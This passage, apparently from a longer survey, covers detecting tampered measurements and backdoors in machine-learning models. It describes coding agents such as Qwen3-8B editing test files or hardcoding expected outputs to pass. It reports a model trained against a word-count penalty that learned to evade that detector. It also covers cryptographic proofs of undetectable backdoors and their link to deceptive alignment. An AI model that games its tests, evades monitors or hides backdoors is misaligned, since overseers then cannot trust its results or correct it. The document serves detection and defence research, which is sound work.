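In the vault dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" acts first and a "robber" second. A diamond has a shine of 5 and a hardness of 5, and its text description contains the word "Diamond". The program then takes three measurements, which check for the highest shine, the highest hardness and that word. In one of Roger and colleagues' programs, the protector's own code does the tampering:

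| Step | Contents afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts | Diamond | All three measurements would be positive |
| The protector replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5 | Diamond | Shine no longer depends on the contents |
| The protector puts a hard rock at the front | Rock, diamond | Hardness will stay at 5 without the diamond |
| The protector replaces the text function with one that always mentions a diamond | Rock, diamond | The description no longer depends on the contents |
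| The robber takes the last item | Rock | The diamond is gone, but all three measurements are positive |

The hardness reading is accurate, since the rock really is that hard, but it no longer indicates a diamond.

If the protector had not replaced the text function, the description would have mentioned only a rock, while shine and hardness still read 5. This disagreement would have shown that something was wrong. Roger and colleagues' most successful technique relies on failed tampering attempts like this.

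The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs, half with positive measurements and half with negative ones, and 20,000 untrusted programs:

| Untrusted programs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 8,000 | 40% |
| Fake positives | 2,000 | 10% |
| All measurements negative | 7,000 | 35% |
| Measurements disagree | 3,000 | 15% |

One in five of the untrusted programs with three positive measurements is therefore a fake. Roger and colleagues raised the share of fakes to 40% in the test data. They also left out test programs in which the diamond survived but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. Programs that tamper with a sensor but keep the diamond are probably harder to classify, so the scores may be higher than a detector would achieve in practice.

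### The techniques

The researchers first trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements from the text. The two simplest baselines don't examine these models' activations. One retrains a model on only the trusted examples, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome itself. The other uses the probability the measurement predictor assigns to every measurement being positive.

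A third approach trains a probe on the predictor's activations, using only trusted examples. It has the same problem as ARC's reporter, because the probe can fit those examples by tracking either what really happened or what the measurements show. On the stories, its AUROC was well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes.

The remaining four techniques also use the untrusted examples. *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples, which have no tampering, from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. The vault dataset has 5,000 programs in the first group and 3,000 in the second. Although the probe is trained on failed tampering, it is meant to detect successful tampering too.

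*Dirtiness probing* compares trusted positives with all untrusted positives, real and fake. The untrusted positives are all less familiar than the trusted ones, but the fakes may be the least familiar. The method resembles the earlier comparisons with trusted inputs, and it fails if the real untrusted positives are as unfamiliar as the fakes.

*Probing after concept erasure* first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, because real and fake positives don't differ in this respect. It finds the direction n between the average activations of untrusted examples with and without all-positive measurements. It then replaces each activation vector z with

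z′ = z − (z · n)n,

where n has length 1. If n = (1, 0), for example, (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). A probe trained on the trusted examples then has to use whatever information is left.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model instead of probing it. The model learns to predict individual measurements on every example, but it doesn't learn the overall answer from untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, since some of those measurements are fake. The overall answer might then depend on the diamond rather than on signs of tampering.

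### Results

The table gives AUROCs for separating real from fake positives in the vault dataset and describes the results for two other datasets. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with the true answers.

| Technique | Uses activations? | Vault | Stories | Text properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simplest baselines | No | Below 0.89 | Poor | Below the best probes |
| Evidence of tampering | Yes | 0.93 | Best, but far from perfect | Better than the baselines |
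| Dirtiness | Yes | 0.91 | Better than the baselines | Better than the baselines |
| Concept erasure | Yes | About 0.9 | Better than the baselines | No clear gain |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | No, retrains the model | 0.89 | Poor | No clear gain |
| Ceiling | Yes | Above 0.93 | Nearly perfect | Well above every technique |

On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. On the vault dataset, Roger and colleagues describe the gap between their best technique and the ceiling as small in some passages and large in others. That technique scored 0.93, so the gap was at most 0.07.

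The results on text properties and function correctness may both be weaker because measurements in those datasets often disagree for reasons other than tampering. For example, a function with an unintentional mistake can pass four tests and fail a fifth. A probe trained on these disagreements therefore doesn't learn to detect tampering. The models also predicted the measurements less accurately in these datasets, with AUROCs of 0.75–0.84, compared with over 0.9 for the vaults and stories.

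The high vault scores don't prove that the probes found the model's knowledge of the diamond. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the techniques worked about as well as before. This suggests that they relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than on an understanding of code. Exclusion fine-tuning probably didn't work for the intended reason either, since a simpler version that dropped the untrusted positives from training altogether scored 0.90.

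In another experiment, the leading technique failed in a way that ARC's argument would predict. The researchers added to each story a statement of whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe then seemed to learn "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "tampering took place", so it missed tampering that the auditor would miss. Training a whole model, rather than just a probe, to predict evidence of tampering raised the AUROC to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions.

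Evidence of tampering also doesn't identify who did it. If an AI successfully defends the sensors against hackers, the predictor's activations may still indicate an attack. Penalising the AI for that would discourage it from protecting its own measurements.

### Is tampering easier to detect than other hidden facts?

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) argues that falsified measurements should be easier to find than hidden knowledge in general. One reason is that failed tampering can leave traces that an honest failure does not. Another is that several measurements normally agree because the outcome occurred, whereas faked measurements agree because something has interfered with each of them. The paper acknowledges that it has no precise definition of tampering that would show whether a given dataset has this structure.

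Even a perfect detector would have limited uses. It could tell the operators of a power plant whether an AI was generating electricity or hacking the meters, because accurate meters would show the plant's real output. It would not help with work that people can't measure, such as judging whether an unfinished line of research will eventually succeed.

Readers of the 2023 article also objected that training an AI against a tampering detector could teach it to avoid detection rather than stop tampering. Roger and colleagues could not test this, because they had written or generated their examples in advance and no model was trying to evade the detector.

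### Coding agents that edit their tests

Later experiments use models that do the cheating themselves. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They ran both versions on the same prompts and built a detector from the activations. But they labelled each reply by which version wrote it, not by whether it cheated, so the detector could succeed by recognising the version.

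In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled behaviour instead. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. In some, the model could edit the test file as well as its solution. In others, the tests were read-only, but the model could still cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code. The prompts allowed cheating because the model rarely cheated otherwise (in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts with read-only tests). Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the attempts using the files and the results of hidden tests.

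The researchers' main activation detector uses two layers to score every token as the model writes, then averages the eight highest scores. They calculated an AUROC for each problem and averaged the results so that detectors could not succeed just by recognising problems that invite cheating.

| What the detector uses | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
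| Word counts | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-8B's judgement when asked | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Activations while writing the code | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations after the added question "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| File features and activations while writing | 0.996 | 0.999 |

When the model could edit the tests, a simple program that inspected the files did slightly better than the activation detector. This is unsurprising, since 98.2% of cheating attempts in that setting changed the test file. The comparison may favour the file-based detector, because the judge that supplied the labels was given some of the same features. Activations helped more when the tests were read-only. Combining activations with file features caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

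Activations can also be checked before the files are finished. Three-quarters of the way through the model's final turn, the activation detector already had an AUROC of 0.949. It added about 3 milliseconds of computing time, while asking the extra question added about 31.

The choice of labels mattered far more than the choice of detector. If only successful cheating is labeled as cheating, a detector learns to treat failed attempts as honest, such as when an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails. When the agent could edit the tests, activation detectors trained this way scored only 0.133–0.650 at finding attempts, and most ranked cheating as less suspicious than honest work. Training them to detect all attempts, successful or not, raised the scores to 0.962–0.998.

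### Using the detector during training

Jiang and colleagues also used the detector to discourage cheating during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. They did this with read-only tests, and the reward for each attempt was

R − λψ.

R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes the tests and has ψ = 1 still receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest failure receives 0. With λ = 2, the same shortcut receives −1.

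The experimental results matched this arithmetic. With λ = 0.5, cheating made up 81% of passing solutions, about the same as with no penalty. With λ = 10, the main detector cut that share from 85% to 1.5%, and honest solutions that passed rose from 8% to 31% of attempts. About 19% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, so many of the honest solutions that passed were still wrong.

When trained with a penalty based on word counts, the model learned to evade it by leaving out telltale comments, and the word-count detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The activation detector, which wasn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of the disguised shortcuts. But the model didn't learn to evade a penalty based on the 22 file features either, so resistance to evasion isn't unique to activations. The longest training run had only 360 steps, and nobody tried a targeted attack on the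 detector.

These scores are higher than those on the vault dataset, but the task is easier in one important respect, because Jiang and colleagues had a judge that could recognise cheating and label thousands of examples. Roger and colleagues assumed that no such judge exists. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training examples, their detectors' AUROC for finding it fell to 0.76–0.82. On a different set of programming problems designed to tempt models into cheating, the main detector scored only 0.634.

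## What can be proved about the limits of detection

Experiments test a detector on the kinds of tampering that researchers thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every possible attack or every possible detector, provided its assumptions hold. Two of the limits already described, the 1/N bound for a single random path and Ball and colleagues' theorems on external filters, apply only to checkers with restricted access. But cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, full access isn't enough to detect tampering, even though a checker who holds all the weights can compute every activation on any input.

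### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could return a model that works normally, except that anyone with a secret key can change its decision by slightly altering an application. The bank wants to know whether it has received such a model.

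Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's. The bank runs a test A, which returns 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows. A test that flags 5% of honest models and 5% of backdoored ones has a difference of zero, and so does a test that flags everything.

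This definition has two main versions. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it using only the model's answers to submitted inputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even when given a complete description of the model, including all the weights. The white-box version therefore rules out detection by any efficient examination of the weights, or of the activations on inputs that the auditor can produce.

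Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to a model from any training procedure. They assume only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of cryptography also requires. Without the attacker's key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights, so carefully chosen test inputs don't help. The weights may still reveal that the model has a backdoor.

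The white-box results cover two much simpler kinds of model. One is a classifier that uses random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output weights. The other is a similar network with a different function in its hidden units.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, as long as the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same way but is very hard to understand. The result relies on a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

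| What the auditor can use | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights | Random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| All the weights | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | A problem about finding hidden patterns in random data is hard |
| All the weights | Any training procedure, followed by obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

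Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, which is broader than what they prove for an auditor with the weights. The result in the last row is also limited to comparisons between obfuscated backdoored models and obfuscated honest ones. An auditor who expected an ordinary network could refuse an obfuscated one without knowing whether it had a backdoor. An auditor with the original file could also compare hashes, but the bank has no original because the suspect company did the training.

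In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built clean and backdoored models of this simple type and found no statistical difference between them (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*).

The backdoor proof for random Fourier features assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. The problems are roughly to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector and to find a full set of short vectors. In November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that these lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient, and that generic lattices lack them. CIRG's *Initial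 Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptography based on unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case that this mainstream cryptography is secure. The backdoor proof only needs the problems to be hard for lattices in general, so the new algorithm does not appear to undermine it.

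The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on many slightly noisy copies of each input and averages the results, so that a small alteration to the input can't change the answer much. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's alteration, but too much noise spoils the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The bank could also require the company to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. That proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker who controls only those can still plant a white-box undetectable backdoor.

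### Auditing a model and checking an input

These theorems concern an auditor who has a model but no particular input to examine. A monitor that checks inputs as they arrive has more information, because whenever someone uses the backdoor, the trigger is in the input. In the toy network from earlier, an auditor who doesn't know about the planted mark could try millions of pages without including it, and h₂ would be zero on every one, but h₂ is 1.2 when a marked page arrives at the monitor.

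Theorems about undetectable backdoored models directly limit only checks that audit a model, such as Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers. Functional attribution and most probes check an input instead, and they might still recognise a triggered input even if nobody can pick out the backdoored model. The drawback of input checks is that they have to run every time someone uses the model.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study checks on a model's inputs, because undetectable backdoors make audits of the model itself impossible in general. They describe the problem as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

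1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function f from an agreed class. The attacker also chooses how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input, x\*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f\* with the trigger.
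5. The defender decides whether the input is the trigger.

The defender sees the function's full description, so they can compute all its intermediate values. They can also draw more random inputs and see the function's answers. Since f and f\* almost always agree, these inputs serve as a trusted set nearly free of tampering. Guessing wins half the time. The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

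### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one six-digit code. The attacker chooses an f that accepts only 271828, and the randomly drawn trigger is 314159. Since f rejects 314159, f\* must accept it, so f\* is the function that accepts only 314159. The two functions differ on just two of the million codes, but the defender can win almost every time by flagging any code that the function accepts, because an honest function accepts a random code with a probability of only one in a million.

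Now suppose the attacker sees the trigger, 314159, before choosing f. The attacker can pick an honest function f that accepts only 314159 and a tampered function f\* that accepts only some other random code. Whether the defender receives f or f\*, it almost always sees a function that accepts one random code, along with an unrelated code that the function rejects. The two cases look alike, so no method can do better than guessing, however much computing power the defender has.

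Defence would also be impossible in general if the attacker could choose the trigger. The roles of f and f\* would then be almost symmetric, since each is a small change to the other and the defender doesn't know which came first. Choosing the trigger at random, after f but before f\*, removes this symmetry.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

The defender's chances depend on how varied the functions in the class are. A standard measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class includes every possible combination of answers. For the six-digit codes, d = 1, because no function accepts two codes.

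Christiano and colleagues prove that, for large d, a defender with unlimited time can win nearly always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise. The method predicts what the answer to the suspect input should be:

1. Draw some random inputs and record the function's answers.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the answer to the suspect input from those examples.
3. Repeat with fresh examples and take a majority vote.
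4. Raise an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

Each set of examples has to be large enough to give a good prediction, but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. With enough votes, the defender's failure rate is provably at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in a million, this bound is 1.5%.

Rare triggers therefore help the defender in this game, although random tests of outputs miss them. If a function agrees with an honest one on almost every input, the trigger has to be an exception to the function's usual behavior, and the defender doesn't have to search for the trigger.

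### What an efficient defender can do

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for anything large. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if the defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length n and in 1/δ. The defender only has to do this when the attacker's ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some polynomial p. Without such a threshold, even a defender with unlimited computing time would lose in all but trivial cases.

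A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, in polynomial time, usually produce a close approximation of that function. The defender can use such an algorithm to make the predictions in the voting method, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

The reverse is false, at least in a theoretical setting where all programs can look up answers in a shared random table. Consider a class in which each function reads its answers from a different part of the table. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, because its answers to new inputs are random. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins automatically.

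The defender's win there means rather little, so Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which the attacker can always plant a backdoor. Each function may now have one exception to the table, but its description lists the exception, so the defender only has to look it up. They conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some class of ordinary, efficient programs is also defendable but not learnable.

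### Decision trees and general circuits

Decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree tests individual bits of the input, branching on each result, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree isn't too large, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree tests on the suspect input, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

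To see why this works, suppose no path in either tree has two questions about the same bit. Then a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs follows any given path with k questions. If the trigger takes a path of j questions in the original tree and k in the backdoored one, at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of inputs follows both paths, and the two trees disagree on all of them. With ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, j + k must be at least 60, so at least one of the paths has 30 or more questions. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million follows a path that long. The trigger's path in the original tree therefore almost certainly has fewer than 30 questions, so its path in the backdoored tree must have more than 30.

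This check looks at how the tree reached its answer. It takes about as long as running the tree once, and it doesn't need a trusted set or any other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it uses the structure of the computation rather than learning what the answer should have been.

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and they can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Under these assumptions, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing at detecting the backdoor, even when the defender has the full circuit and the only input whose answer the backdoor changes.

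This result is stronger than a failure to audit the model, because anyone who could tell the backdoored circuit from the honest one without the trigger could win the game by ignoring the input. It also applies to activations, because the defender can compute the value at every gate. A defender with unlimited time would win this version of the game, so the information needed for detection is available, but no efficient method can extract it.

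Even a much simpler backdoor can defeat a mechanistic defence that checks each gate separately for unusual values. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a harmless one on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every possible combination of values entering a gate occurs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger produces no rare combination at any gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the backdoor, because part of the new version is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to reorganise a computation before it can detect what is unusual about it.

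### How far the theorems reach language models

None of these results settles whether someone can detect tampering in a language model trained and released in the usual way. Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer, but training a random-feature model does not. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could survive further training. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models, but the extension needs a further assumption about hiding messages in text, and they describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". The theorems are also about what happens as n grows, which does not determine whether a particular test fails on a particular model.

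The encouraging results have gaps too. Nobody has shown that large language models belong to an efficiently learnable class. The defence in the game also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, but a real attacker can choose it.

Worst-case theorems may have little bearing on the tampering that people will encounter. Many of the backdoors in the experiments left traces, such as memorised triggers or a prominent direction in the activations. An attacker who can succeed with a crude backdoor has little reason to build a cryptographic one. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to reverse engineer.

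Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. The people who trained such a model would have its training data and a record of the process, which might be enough to detect the deception. In the obfuscated circuits, for example, the secret key used to build the backdoor would make the trigger easy to recognise. But with deceptive alignment the trigger is not chosen at random, so the defender loses that protection. A defence that learns a replacement model is also less convincing, because a similar learning process produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, but they have few examples.

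Good results against known attacks don't establish a limit on how well an unknown attack could do. If a detector catches all of 100 backdoors chosen at random from a collection, we can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 3% of that collection. That figure doesn't apply to a backdoor that someone designs after studying the detector. In experiments, attacks or models optimised against a particular activation detector have defeated it.

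Both readings can be right because they concern different attackers. Measured detection rates are useful evidence about someone who copies a known method and doesn't know which detector to expect. They are much weaker evidence about a supplier who controls the whole training process and can test each version against published detectors before releasing it.
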